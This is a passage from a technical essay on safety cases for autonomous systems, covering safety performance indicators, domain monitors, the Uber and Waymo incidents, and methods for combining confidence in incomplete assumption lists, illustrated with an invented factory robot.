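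Observation is needed to determine how heavy the tail is in a particular place, and the slides have a question mark after the term. Celin's data suggest a long tail even on one short route in good weather, since the number of arrangements seen only once was still growing after 23,412 samples. Most of those arrangements were probably harmless. A fenced hall with 40 workers should have a shorter tail than a city, and the manufacturer can check this by tracking whether the number of kinds seen only once falls.

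### Rarity and harm

The unseen mass gives every unknown kind a weight equal to its probability, whether it ends in a needless stop or a death. Koopman's rule is that "risk matters more than frequency". If kind $i$ has probability $p_i$ and the robot misses the worker in a fraction $h_i$ of such crossings, the unseen kinds add

$$\sum_{i\ \text{unseen}} p_i h_i$$

to the rate of missed workers. Data about how often situations occur limit the sum of the $p_i$ but provide no information about the $h_i$.

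The unseen mass in the factory's records is 0.12 percent, so the tolerance of one missed worker in 10 million holds only if the robot fails in fewer than one in 12,000 crossings of unknown kinds. Celin tried to account for importance by giving arrangements with up to three vehicles twice the weight of the others, because injury crashes are more likely in free-flowing traffic. This raised the measured completeness from 24.5 to 32.4 percent without any new data. Such weights can be assigned only to classes that somebody has already defined.

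The manufacturer could instead look at how the robot performed the first time it met each kind of crossing. If 60 new kinds appeared after the robot entered service and it failed to detect the worker in three of them, one in 20 is a better guess than one in 12,000 for the failure rate on the next new kind. This assumes that later new kinds will resemble earlier ones. But common kinds tend to appear first, and a hazard that appears once in ten years may have little in common with them.

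## Evidence from systems in use

Once the robot is in use, people in the hall will create situations that no review or trial included. The manufacturer can keep checking its safety case against these situations, but whether it finds a missing assumption depends on what it measures. The factory's numbers and events are again invented.

### Safety performance indicators

UL 4600, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products*, is a standard for the safety cases of vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision. The current edition is the third (UL, 2023). It gives engineers long lists of topics to consider but describes these lists as non-exhaustive, so a company can cover every listed topic and still miss an assumption. Partly for this reason, the standard also requires safety performance indicators (SPIs).

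Koopman and Kane (2021), in *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators*, define an SPI as a measured quantity with a threshold, attached to a particular claim in the safety case. If the quantity is on the wrong side of the threshold, the claim is false and somebody has to revise the case. UL 4600 uses the same definition, according to *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024). A measurement without a threshold is not an SPI. For example, the percentage of pedestrians that a car's camera overlooks is not an SPI on its own, because whether 1 percent is good enough depends on what the other sensors detect. A measurement that affects no safety claim, such as how smoothly the car takes corners, is not an SPI either.

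SPIs use the same kind of data as ordinary evidence, but for a different purpose. Wagner and Carlan (2024), in *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework*, explain that engineers mostly collect evidence before an assessment, to support a claim, whereas an SPI detects situations in which the claim may be false. The robot's manufacturer could begin with these five:

| What the factory measures | Claim or assumption | Violation |
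|---|---|---|
| Camera self-tests that fail | The camera is in working order | More than 1 in 1,000 |
| Temperature difference between overalls and walls | The overalls stand out from the background | Less than 4 °C |
| Braking distance from full speed | The floor is dry enough | More than 1.1 m |
| Gap left when the robot stops for a worker who is standing still | The robot stops before it reaches the worker | Less than 0.7 m |
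| Bumper contacts with people | The robot stops before it reaches the worker | Any |

Safety engineers call an indicator "lagging" if it counts past harm or near misses, and "leading" if it warns of future ones. Bumper contacts are lagging and the other four are leading. UL 4600 does not accept lagging indicators alone. It also strongly recommends checking the leading indicators' predictions against later data from the lagging ones, and correcting the leading indicators if they were wrong.

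### Indicators on assumptions and on the claim

The first three indicators in the table measure conditions that the engineers had already thought of, so they can show that a listed assumption has become false but can't reveal an unlisted one. The guide-word study found that the controller brakes only for warm patches, so the robot won't stop for a worker who is cooler than the oven wall behind. In that situation the camera passes its self-test, the temperatures differ by more than 4 °C and the floor is dry, so all three indicators stay within their limits while the robot drives at the worker.

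An indicator on the safety claim can, provided that the factory measures the assumptions as well and compares the two.

| Listed assumptions | Does the robot stop in time? | What the manufacturer learns |
|---|---|---|
| All hold | Yes | Nothing new |
| One is false | Yes | Luck or a safety margin prevented a collision |
| One is false | No | A listed assumption failed, and there may be a gap as well |
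| All hold | No | The list is incomplete |

Ratiu and colleagues suggest that software should look for the situation in the last row, using "meta-SPIs", which are indicators about the other indicators. One reports any loss that occurs without a violation lower down in the safety case. Another reports a violation attached to a high-level claim when there is no violation in the indicators beneath it. Ratiu and colleagues intend meta-SPIs to check whether a company has chosen enough SPIs, and have not tried them on a real fleet. The same reports also point to a missing assumption.

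Somebody still has to investigate each signal, because an indicator doesn't catch every failure of its claim. For example, the camera may pass its self-test with a thin film of oil on the lens, and the log would then show that all the assumptions held, although one was false. The robot's infrared records also leave out the workers it failed to detect, so the factory needs the bumper and the separate video camera to measure the claim.

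The more serious drawback is that an indicator reacts only after its claim has failed, and by then somebody may be hurt. Measuring the safety margin helps with gaps that have a gradual effect. The robot normally stops a metre short of a worker who is standing still, but steam from the parts washer halves this distance. This violates the fourth indicator before the robot touches anyone, even if nobody had thought of steam. There is no such warning with the cool worker, because the robot doesn't brake at all. The first sign is a bumper contact or a worker who jumps aside and reports it.

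### One failure or a trend

A safety claim usually tolerates some failures, which makes violations harder to identify. Koopman and Kane give the example of a fleet whose safety case allows one incident of a certain type every 100 million kilometres. A single incident could be the one allowed, so engineers have to examine the whole fleet's history.

The factory tolerates one missed worker in 10 million crossings and has 1,000 crossings a day. If the robot only just met this limit, the expected number of misses in a year would be 0.0365, and the chance of at least one would be

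$$1 - e^{-0.0365} \approx 3.6\%.$$

A miss in the first year is therefore strong evidence that the robot doesn't meet the limit. If 40 such factories pool their records, they should expect about 1.5 misses a year even if the robot meets the limit, so one or two would be unremarkable. The probability of five or more would be less than 2 percent.

The rate is the right test of whether a list is *sufficiently* complete. To find what is missing, the manufacturer has to examine individual misses, including those within the allowance. One miss in which every listed assumption held proves the list has a gap, even if the rate is acceptable.

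The absence of violations proves much less, especially at first. Wagner and Carlan expect every SPI to be satisfied when a system enters service, but say confidence in this result is low because there is so little data. They also warn developers not to accept poor initial quality in the expectation that later updates will fix the faults. A developer who did so would be putting the people around the system at risk to find the assumptions missing from the list.

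Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, connect indicators to the risk model behind a safety case and use the measurements to revise the risk assessment. Their example is an aircraft that taxis by itself. These revisions keep the risk estimate up to date, but if a failure occurs that the model doesn't include, engineers have to extend the model before it can use that observation.

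### Monitors of the operational design domain

A domain monitor checks during operation whether a system is still in the conditions it was designed for, and slows or stops it if not. For example, a moisture sensor can halt the robot on a wet floor. Koopman and Kane distinguish such monitors from safety performance indicators (SPIs), because a single vehicle can do nothing about many SPI violations, and some are visible only in fleet-wide records.

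Such a monitor enforces the limits in the domain's description, so it can't enforce one that is absent. On 20 April 2026 an empty robotaxi belonging to the American company Waymo came to a flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 40 miles per hour. Cars running the same software might slow down for such water but not stop, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo submitted to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. Waymo restricted operation in bad weather and updated its maps the same day, as Fox Business reports in *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*. NHTSA's acknowledgement of the recall describes these steps as an interim remedy, with the permanent one still in development. Waymo had in effect added an assumption about the weather before it changed how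 the car responds to water.

A monitor also fails if it can't detect the condition it is supposed to enforce. In another recall, Waymo's cars could enter a closed construction zone on a freeway and continue at speed. According to NHTSA, Waymo restricted freeway driving and promised software that detects when the car is in such a zone. Without that software, a rule against driving in construction zones would have helped little. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that in November the company recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles because some had entered closed freeway lanes and some had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals.

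Other monitors flag any input that looks unlike the training data. They can react to conditions that nobody listed, although Burton and Herd observed that developers must first define what counts as familiar. Such a monitor on the factory robot might flag a dark figure against a bright wall as unusual. It would not flag a worker exactly as warm as the wall, because the picture would look like an ordinary wall with nobody in front of it.

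### Operational claim points

A safety case also has to assign the checking to somebody. Designers often list "standard operating procedures" as an assumption and leave the rest to the operator. Fenn, Hawkins and Nicholson (2024), in *A New Approach to Creating Clear Operational Safety Arguments*, propose marking such assumptions in the diagram with an operational claim point, which has the same black square as an assurance claim point but leads to a separate argument about what people will do while the system is in use.

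The main example is again the insulin pump, whose safety case assumes "routine use". An operational claim point on that assumption requires an argument that patients will use the pump in this way. In hospitals, the argument relies on written procedures and audits. Elsewhere it relies on training and regular check-ups, with separate branches for children, newly diagnosed patients and established patients. These branches could also hide a gap, since an experienced patient whose eyesight is failing would count as "established".

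The pump's list of hazards has both an assurance claim point and an operational one. The first needs an argument that the list was sufficiently complete at the time of design, and the second needs an argument that somebody will identify new hazards if they arise. The division is useful because a manufacturer who can't show that the list is complete may still be able to show that somebody would soon notice a gap. But the second argument doesn't replace the first, since a new hazard may harm a patient before anyone identifies it.

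For the robot, an operational claim point on the list of five assumptions could require the factory to investigate every bumper contact, let workers report near misses without being blamed, and consult the manufacturer before installing an oven or buying new jackets. Otherwise, the factory would have no reason to think that new jackets could affect the robot.

Some specialists doubt that safety cases are suitable for daily operations. Fenn and colleagues cite research which found that operational managers think about following rules and keeping protective barriers intact, but seldom about risk. Other researchers concluded that operators should monitor the barriers and leave the safety case to the designers. Fenn and colleagues answer that operators need a simpler presentation, because people who see only the barriers don't understand how each one contributes to safety. Understanding this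 can help operators notice missing assumptions. For example, a shift leader who knows that the robot needs 2 metres to stop, and not just that the floor must be dry, may also worry about the ramp.

### A pedestrian outside a crossing

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself on a dry road with street lighting, with an operator in the driver's seat, according to *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* states that Herzberg was walking a bicycle across the road about 400 feet from the nearest intersection.

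Uber's car detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact. But according to Smart Cities Dive's summary of the NTSB's findings, Uber had not programmed it to react to people who cross outside a crosswalk. The design therefore relied on pedestrians crossing at crosswalks. The software kept changing its classification of her, so it couldn't predict her path, and it recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact.

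It also depended on the operator to watch the road and take over. The operator was watching a video, and less than five months earlier Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, according to Fortune (2019). Uber later made extensive changes to the system and told the NTSB that the new software would have identified Herzberg and begun controlled braking more than 4 seconds before impact.

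Uber might have exposed the problem without a death by tracking a leading indicator, such as how often the software reclassified an object in the car's path. It reclassified Herzberg several times in the 4.4 seconds between detecting her and recognising the emergency, and it had probably done the same with other people who crossed safely. This indicator is easy to suggest in hindsight, but beforehand somebody would have had to connect it to a claim about predicting where people will go.

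### School buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In September 2025, some of Waymo's cars began to slow or stop for such buses correctly and then drive on too soon. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (NHTSA, 2025), in which Waymo describes the defect, traces it to two parts of the software. A feature that keeps the car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles had been in the software for some time without causing this problem. Then a new release changed how the car predicts what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, the car sometimes drove on because its software calculated that it was in the bus's way.

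The old feature thus depended on the prediction software not reporting a blocked bus when the bus was standing still to let children on or off. In the language of contracts between components, this condition was a demand on the prediction software, and the new release violated it.

Indicators that tracked the behaviour itself exposed the defect. Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September, although the police issued no citation for it. In October its engineers investigated a rise in the rate of cars passing buses with the stop arm out, and found the cause. NHTSA had meanwhile opened its own investigation after a single incident. It reasoned that, with Waymo's cars covering about two million miles a week, similar incidents had very likely occurred.

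Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The last car received the new software 56 days after the first known case, by which time the fleet had driven roughly 16 million miles. Ratiu and colleagues list a late response as one of the main objections to relying on indicators. Here the indicator worked, the repair was fairly quick and none of the cars hit anyone, but Waymo still knows of 12 citations from those weeks.

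These figures also depend heavily on what one counts. The relevant rate is citations per encounter with a stopped school bus. Twelve citations in about seven weeks is one for every 1.2 million miles or so, which sounds rare, but most of those miles involved no school bus. The school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 incidents rather than 12, according to an email that Topka, the head of defect investigations at NHTSA, sent to Waymo before the recall.

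The remedy removed one cause, but cars continued to pass buses. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up children. It sent a message to a remote assistant in Michigan asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, according to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The NTSB has yet to determine the cause, but the car relied on the assistant's answer being correct, so no change to the feature that avoids blocking buses would have prevented this.

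In November 2026 NHTSA began to examine whether the recall had worked. Most of the incidents occurred after November 2025, when Waymo said it had finished updating its cars, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replies that it has received no citation involving a school bus since March 2026, St-Pierre (2026) reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because schools close for the summer and the police issue a citation only if an officer or a bus camera catches the car. The rate at which Waymo's own recordings show its cars passing stopped buses would be a much better indicator.

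The same claim can fail more than once, each time because of a different missing or false assumption. Engineers who find and remove the cause of a violation should therefore leave the indicator in place in case the claim fails again.

### Missing or merely false

Only the original list can show whether an assumption was missing or was listed and proved false. Outsiders have no such list for Uber's or Waymo's cars. According to Fortune, Uber's test unit had no formal safety plan, so it probably had no document that could have listed either condition. Waymo's recall reports describe defects and remedies but do not include the safety case. Waymo's engineers may have listed the condition about blocked buses and failed to check it after the new release, or they may never have thought of it.

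Whether a crash reveals a missing assumption also depends on how broadly the list was worded. If a safety case for Uber's car had assumed that "the software predicts the path of every road user", the crash would have proved a listed assumption false. If it had assumed only that the sensors worked and the road was dry, the list would have omitted the condition about crosswalks. An investigator should therefore ask whether each entry was specific enough to check beforehand.

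If a listed assumption turns out to be false, the company needs better checks. If the assumption was never listed, the company also has to ask why its search didn't find it and what else the same search would have missed.

These cases show that real systems have depended on conditions their developers had not secured, including at a company with a large fleet and extensive monitoring. They can't be used to estimate how often lists of assumptions are incomplete, because we know about them only through reports that an official body or the developer made after something went wrong, and nobody reports the systems whose lists were good enough. The number of reports may also be misleading, because a company that monitors its cars carefully will find more violations than one that doesn't. To estimate the frequency, researchers would have to choose a group of safety cases before any incident, follow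 the systems for a fixed period and compare every failure with the original list.

### Duties after release

UL 4600 has the most detailed requirements for learning from use. As Ratiu and colleagues summarise them, a company must include SPIs in the safety case, collect violations of them and improve the product in response. When it updates the software, it must consider whether the SPIs need updating too, which is relevant to the school-bus defect. One clause also covers using data that belong to no SPI to improve the SPIs. Such data are particularly useful for finding missing assumptions, because they may show a pattern that no one expected.

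UL 4600 isn't a law, and legal duties vary by country and product. In the United States, companies have to report safety defects to NHTSA in the kind of document that Waymo submitted, which makes defects public once a company has identified them. China has adopted a mandatory standard for automated driving that takes effect on 1 July 2027, Xinhua reports in *适用于L3级和L4级 自动驾驶系统安全要求国标发布* (2026). It requires systems to be at least as safe as a competent and attentive driver. Cui Dongshu, of a Chinese car industry association, told Xinhua that the standard also requires manufacturers to manage safety throughout a system's life and keep a safety file. In Britain, the Law Commissions recommended a regulator for automated vehicles in use. TRL, a transport research organisation, advises that such a regulator needs both leading and lagging indicators and should not rely on accident statistics alone.

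Adler and Klaes point out that for factory robots, the European Union's Machinery Directive requires only that a *fault* in the control software not lead to a hazardous situation. A robot that fails to detect a worker who is cooler than the wall behind them has no fault in this sense, because its software does exactly what the engineers specified. The EU has since adopted a regulation to replace the directive.

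An American standard published in September 2026 covers the daily operating responsibilities of companies that use industrial mobile robots, according to Automation World's *New ANSI Standard Completes Industrial Mobile Robot Safety Series* (2026). These companies are well placed to notice a change in the hall, such as a new oven. But they may not know that the robot's camera depends on the temperature of the walls, so news of the change has to reach someone at the manufacturer who does.

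## Combining the evidence and acting on the doubt that remains

The robot's manufacturer now has a list of assumptions, the results of several searches for gaps, some trial data and a plan for monitoring. Somebody has to weigh all of this and decide whether the robot may work near people. The decision would be easier with a single figure for how likely the list is to be complete. (The factory's numbers are again invented.)

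*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) gives one historical example in favor of stating confidence as a number and one against. People disagreed about what a "fair chance" of success meant before the Bay of Pigs invasion, which contributed to its failure, and a number would have been clearer. Before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, engineers worried about how its seals would behave in the cold, but managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the uncertainty.

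### Two searches that find nothing

Suppose the manufacturer thinks there is a 50 percent chance that its list still has a serious gap. A team that would find 80 percent of such gaps searches the list and finds nothing. This result is certain if there is no gap and has a probability of 0.2 if there is one, so by Bayes' rule

$$P(\text{gap} \mid \text{nothing found}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.2}{0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 1} \approx 17\%.$$

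If a second, independent team is equally good and also finds nothing, the probability falls to about 4 percent, because both teams would miss a gap only $0.2 \times 0.2 = 4$ percent of the time.

But suppose that neither team could recognise 15 percent of the possible gaps, such as those that only a camera specialist would notice. Each team still finds 80 percent overall, so it misses that 15 percent and another 5 percent by bad luck. The probability that both teams miss the same gap is now about 15.3 percent, and the probability that a gap exists after two empty searches is 13 percent.

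| Searches that found nothing | Independent teams | Teams with the same blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| One | 17% | 17% |
| Two | 4% | 13% |
| Ten | Less than 0.001% | 13% |

With a shared blind spot, the eight searches after the second are worth almost nothing.

The result also depends on guesses. The two groups at the London clinic each found only about a third of the other's risks. At that rate, one empty search would lower the chance of a gap only from 50 percent to 40. A manufacturer that has found new gaps with every method so far might start at 90 percent instead. An empty search by a team that finds 80 percent of gaps would then still leave a 64 percent chance of a gap. The calculation is most useful for comparing searches, since a different kind of team is the better choice from any of these starting points.

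### Arguments with two legs

Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004), in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, describe a similar limit on testing. In their example, if a protection system's software handles 4,603 test demands without failing, engineers can be 99 percent confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 demands. This assumes that the tests are representative of real use and independent of one another.

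Let $\alpha$ be the doubt that remains if this assumption is true, here 0.01, and let $q$ be the doubt about the assumption itself. If engineers cautiously treat the claim as false whenever the assumption is false, their total doubt is at most

$$\alpha(1-q) + q.$$

With $q = 0.01$, the total is about 0.02, twice the figure from the tests alone. Doubling the number of tests reduces $\alpha$ to 0.0001 but the total only to 0.0101, and no amount of testing will reduce the total below 0.01.

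Engineers can respond by adding a second "leg" to the argument, with different evidence and different assumptions. For the protection software at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, one leg concerned the quality of the development process and the other concerned the finished product. If two legs each gave 90 percent confidence and were independent, together they would give 99 percent. Bloomfield and Littlewood think such independence is unlikely in practice. They point out that physicists were overconfident for more than a century about how accurately they knew constants such as the speed of light, even though physicists all over the world check one another's experiments.

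Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, modelled an argument with one leg based on testing and another based on a proof that the program meets its specification. Testers need an oracle, which is a way to judge whether each result is correct. An error in the specification may also affect the oracle, making both legs unreliable. In one fairly plausible example, the second leg reduced the doubt to a third. In other cases, adding an entirely successful second leg lowered confidence. Littlewood and Wright take no position on whether this would happen when experts judge real systems.

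In the factory example, passing another test could lower confidence that the robot is safe. After the trials, the manufacturer is 90 percent sure that its checklist of crossings is a good one. It puts the probability that the robot is safe at 99 percent if the checklist is good and 50 percent if it is poor, so its overall confidence is 94 percent. A second team then tests the software against the same checklist, and it passes. A good checklist is demanding, so the software had only an even chance of passing one, but it would certainly have passed a poor one. The pass therefore raises the probability that the checklist is poor from 10 to 18 percent. Even if passing a good checklist proved that the robot was safe, overall confidence would fall to 91 percent.

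### Passing confidence up the argument

A real safety case has many claims, and several methods exist for calculating confidence in the top one from confidence in those below. If a conclusion needs all of its $n$ supporting claims, and these are independent, the product method multiplies their confidences $c_i$. The sum-of-doubts method doesn't assume independence and gives a lower bound:

$$c_{\text{product}} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} c_i, \qquad c_{\text{sum}} = \max\Bigl(0,\; 1 - \sum_{i=1}^{n} (1 - c_i)\Bigr).$$

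*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* applies both methods to its seven-day limit for responding to a new type of cyberattack. This fragment of the safety case has seven parts that each need a probability. Both methods require a probability of about 99.3 percent for each part to reach 95 percent confidence in the claim. If each part had a probability of 95 percent, confidence in the claim would be only 70 percent by the product method and 65 percent by the sum of doubts. The researchers expect that 99.3 percent would be extremely hard to justify for any of these parts, and the full safety case has many more parts.

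Both methods also penalise an author for listing assumptions. If a case lists seven assumptions, each held with 99 percent confidence, the product is 93 percent. If a careful reviewer finds an eighth and is 95 percent confident that it holds, the product falls to 89 percent, although the robot has not changed. An author who missed the eighth assumption would report 93 percent.

Bloomfield and Rushby once proposed these two methods but no longer recommend them for general use. They now choose a calculation according to how the supporting claims relate to the conclusion. The table shows their results for three claims with confidences of 90, 85 and 80 percent.

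| Relation of the three claims to the conclusion | Calculation | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| All are necessary, and their dependence is unknown | Sum of doubts | 55% |
| All are necessary and independent | Multiply the confidences | 61% |
| Each builds on the ones before it | Multiply conditional confidences | 76% |
| Each covers an equal, separate share of the cases | Average | 85% |
| One removes every doubt that the others remove | Take the highest | 90% |
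| Each independently removes doubts about the whole conclusion | Multiply the doubts | 99.7% |

The third row uses conditional confidences of 89 and 95 percent for the second and third claims. Combined confidence in the same three claims can range from 55 to 99.7 percent depending on the calculation, so an auditor should check why a calculation was chosen before checking the arithmetic. In the cyberattack example, the developer can revise its safety case only after detecting the attack, and switches the system off only after revising it. Multiplication is therefore correct, and multiplying the example's illustrative figures gives 22 percent.

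### Belief, disbelief and uncertainty

A probability of 50 percent may mean that the evidence is evenly balanced or that there is no evidence at all. Subjective logic distinguishes these cases by dividing an opinion into belief $b$, disbelief $d$ and uncertainty $u$. If $r$ observations support a claim and $s$ count against it, a common rule, which Herd and colleagues describe, is

$$b = \frac{r}{r+s+2}, \qquad d = \frac{s}{r+s+2}, \qquad u = \frac{2}{r+s+2}.$$

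With no observations, uncertainty is 1. With 49 observations on each side, belief and disbelief are both 0.49 and uncertainty is only 0.02.

Suppose the robot's camera detects 199 of 200 workers. Its measured recall is 99.5 percent, but the formula gives 98.5 percent belief, 0.5 percent disbelief and 1 percent uncertainty. In *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, Herd and Burton apply subjective logic to measures of this kind and find in their experiments that single figures tend to overestimate a machine-learning model's performance.

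This correction allows for a small sample but not for situations the sample leaves out. If all 200 workers were standing upright, testing another 2,000 upright workers would reduce the uncertainty to about 0.1 percent but provide no information about workers who kneel. The manufacturer would have to recognize that its choice of workers is open to doubt and express that doubt as a separate opinion.

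Herd and colleagues offer two ways to treat a listed assumption. An author can keep the conclusion conditional up to the top of the case, as in "the robot is safe, provided that the hazard list is complete". Or the author can combine this conditional opinion with an opinion about the assumption and report one result. The conditional version is better when nobody can estimate how complete the list is, because the decision-maker can see what the figure leaves out.

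In their worked example, Herd and colleagues vary the opinion about whether the hazard list is complete. They label the lowest setting "full uncertainty", but its values represent total disbelief. The example therefore shows how confidence falls when people are sure the list is incomplete, not when they don't know whether it is complete. *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* (Guiochet, Do Hoang and Kaaniche, 2015) describes an older method with the opposite limitation. It fixes disbelief at zero, so it can represent weak evidence that a list is complete but not evidence that it is incomplete, such as the discovery of a new hazard.

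### Counterexamples and replies

Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA examined twelve methods for calculating confidence and constructed examples in which the methods give implausible results. Bloomfield and Rushby reply to several of these examples.

When an argument has many well-supported claims and one very weak one, averaging hides the weak one. If the robot's case has 19 claims at 99 percent confidence and one, that the brakes work, at 1 percent, the average is 94 percent. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that they calculate confidence only after reviewers have judged every claim to be true, so the process would have stopped at the claim about the brakes. This is a fair defence of their procedure, but it means that the reviewers provide the protection and the number adds little.

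The result can also depend on how an author divides up the claims. Two claims at 95 and 50 percent average 72.5 percent, but if the author splits the first into ten smaller claims, each also at 95 percent, the average rises to 90.9 percent. Bloomfield and Rushby call this example contrived, because arguments divide naturally and smaller claims would have different confidences. Their weighted average is a stronger answer. If the ten smaller claims share the original claim's weight of one half, the result stays at 72.5 percent, but someone then has to justify the weights.

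The most relevant counterexample concerns whether a hazard list is complete. In a method by Xingyu Zhao and colleagues, when confidence that the list was complete rose from 0.01 to 99.9 percent, confidence that the system was safe rose only from 86.4 to 90.0 percent. Graydon and Holloway found such a small change implausible. Bloomfield and Rushby instead multiply confidence that the list is complete by confidence in the other claims, which is 90 percent in this example. They would reject the case outright if confidence in the list's completeness were only 0.01 percent.

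Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025), in *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*, prefer to avoid numbers. They classify each claim as true, false or uncertain, and if the justification for a step is uncertain or false, the conclusion becomes uncertain whatever the other evidence. They mention that one could turn this rule into probabilities by setting confidence to 50 percent when the justification fails, but they advise against it because the numbers would look more precise than the knowledge behind them. Their rule is still useful for comparison:

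| Confidence in the hazard list | Zhao and colleagues | Bloomfield and Rushby | Hafver and colleagues' numerical version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 90.0% | 89.9% | 90.0% |
| 85% | 89.5% | 76.5% | 84.0% |
| 0.01% | 86.4% | 0.009% | 50.0% |

The methods give different probabilities that the system is safe if the list is *incomplete*. Zhao and colleagues' results imply about 86 percent, Bloomfield and Rushby use zero, and the third column uses 50 percent. Herd and colleagues don't discuss the counterexamples, but they recommend assuming high disbelief when there is little data on what happens if an assumption fails, which would give results close to Bloomfield and Rushby's.

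Zero is a cautious choice, sometimes too cautious. In another of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, testing gives 95 percent confidence that a program has no unreachable code, and automated analysis of the code gives 90 percent. If the two methods are independent, together they give 99.5 percent. Bloomfield and Rushby then multiply this by 90 percent confidence that the methods are diverse and independent, which gives 89.5 percent, less than testing alone. Even if the analysis added nothing, the 95 percent from testing would remain, and counting it instead of zero would give about 99 percent.

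### Assumptions that nobody listed

None of these methods can assign a number to an assumption that nobody has listed. They can only make a general allowance for such assumptions. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest several places to put this allowance, such as a side claim that the list is complete, a category for "everything else", or a residual concern that stands for a missing part of the argument. In an example with two hazards, they assign 10 percent of the risk to everything else and 80 percent confidence to that category. There is no obvious way to check whether 10 percent is right.

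*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* proposes asking several language models to act as a panel of experts and estimate such probabilities. This makes the estimates easier to reproduce, but the models may still overlook the same things.

Hafver and colleagues have a useful test for what an author may assume. There must be a reliable way to enforce the assumption or to detect and respond to its failure, or it must be reasonable to require somebody else to control it. The factory can enforce a rule about overalls, so that assumption passes. "Nothing is missing from this list" fails, because nobody can enforce it and the first sign that it is false may be an injury. Under their rules, the top claim would then remain uncertain and the manufacturer would have to refine its argument. They haven't yet tried the method on real cases, where a strict reading might lead them to reject almost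 everything.

A number can summarise a judgement about completeness and show which further search would change that judgement most, but it doesn't measure completeness. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that no single measure can represent confidence in a safety case.

### From confidence to risk

For the decision, the manufacturer also needs to know how much harm a gap could do. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a formula from guidance by the International Atomic Energy Agency. If $P$ is the probability that the safety argument is correct, $R_1$ the risk if it is correct and $R_2$ the risk if it is not, the overall risk is

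$$R = P R_1 + (1 - P) R_2.$$

Suppose the robot misses one worker in 20 million crossings if the list is complete and one in 100,000 if it has a serious gap. The factory's limit is one in 10 million. With a 4 percent chance of a gap, the overall rate is about one in 2.2 million, and with a 13 percent chance it is about one in 740,000. Both rates are above the limit, and almost all of the risk comes from the possible gap.

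To meet the limit through better evidence alone, the manufacturer would have to reduce the probability of a gap to 0.5 percent. It can't do this with searches that share a blind spot, because the probability would stay at 13 percent however many it carried out. It can also reduce $R_2$ by making the robot less dangerous when the list is incomplete.

### Four responses in a hall and in a yard

Hawkins and colleagues give four ways to deal with an assurance deficit: change the system's design, change how people operate it, change the safety argument, or gather more evidence for the confidence argument. How well each works depends on the surroundings. The table compares the closed factory hall with an open work yard that cyclists and visitors can enter.

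| Response | Closed hall | Open yard | New assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design: add a laser scanner that stops the robot for any solid object | Crates cause some needless stops | Rain and blowing leaves cause many more | The scanner works where the camera fails |
| Operation: slow the robot and keep people out of its way | A fence and training are practical | Cyclists may still ride into its path | People obey the rules, and the gate stays shut |
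| Argument: add a second leg based on a year of video records | Most crossings are by the same 40 workers | Visitors and vehicles keep changing | Next year will resemble this one |
| Evidence: stage crossings in steam and consult a camera specialist | A team can test the main conditions | New conditions continue to appear | The tests resemble real crossings |

The scanner does the most to reduce the need for a complete list. Suppose it detects 99 percent of the workers the camera misses. With a 13 percent chance of a gap in the list, the overall rate falls to about one miss in 74 million crossings. Even if the list certainly had a gap, the rate would be one in 10 million, which just meets the limit. Like the bumper, the scanner protects against causes that nobody has thought of.

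However, the 99 percent must apply when the camera fails, not to crossings in general. Steam can weaken both infrared radiation and a laser beam. If the gap concerned steam and the scanner detected only half of the workers the camera missed, the rate would be one in 200,000. The scanner thus replaces a long list of assumptions about the camera with a shorter list about causes that affect both sensors. In the yard, the scanner may also stop the robot so often that somebody switches it off.

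Changes to operation vary in how much they help with unknown gaps. A ban on cold-store jackets excludes one known danger, while a fence excludes bicycles, stray dogs and anything else that can't get through it, including things nobody listed. Slowing the robot helps in the hall, where at 0.3 metres per second it can stop within 17 centimetres on a dry floor. Slowing is less effective in the yard, because the camera would have to react to a cyclist approaching at 5 metres per second from 3.4 metres away, and its range is only 3 metres. The manufacturer could ban bicycles, but that would make the yard a controlled space like the hall.

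A second leg makes the argument less dependent on any one set of assumptions, although year-long video records will still mislead if nobody recognises what they show. The manufacturer still needs a complete list of assumptions even with evidence for the confidence argument, because that evidence only makes it more likely that the list is complete, or shows that it isn't.

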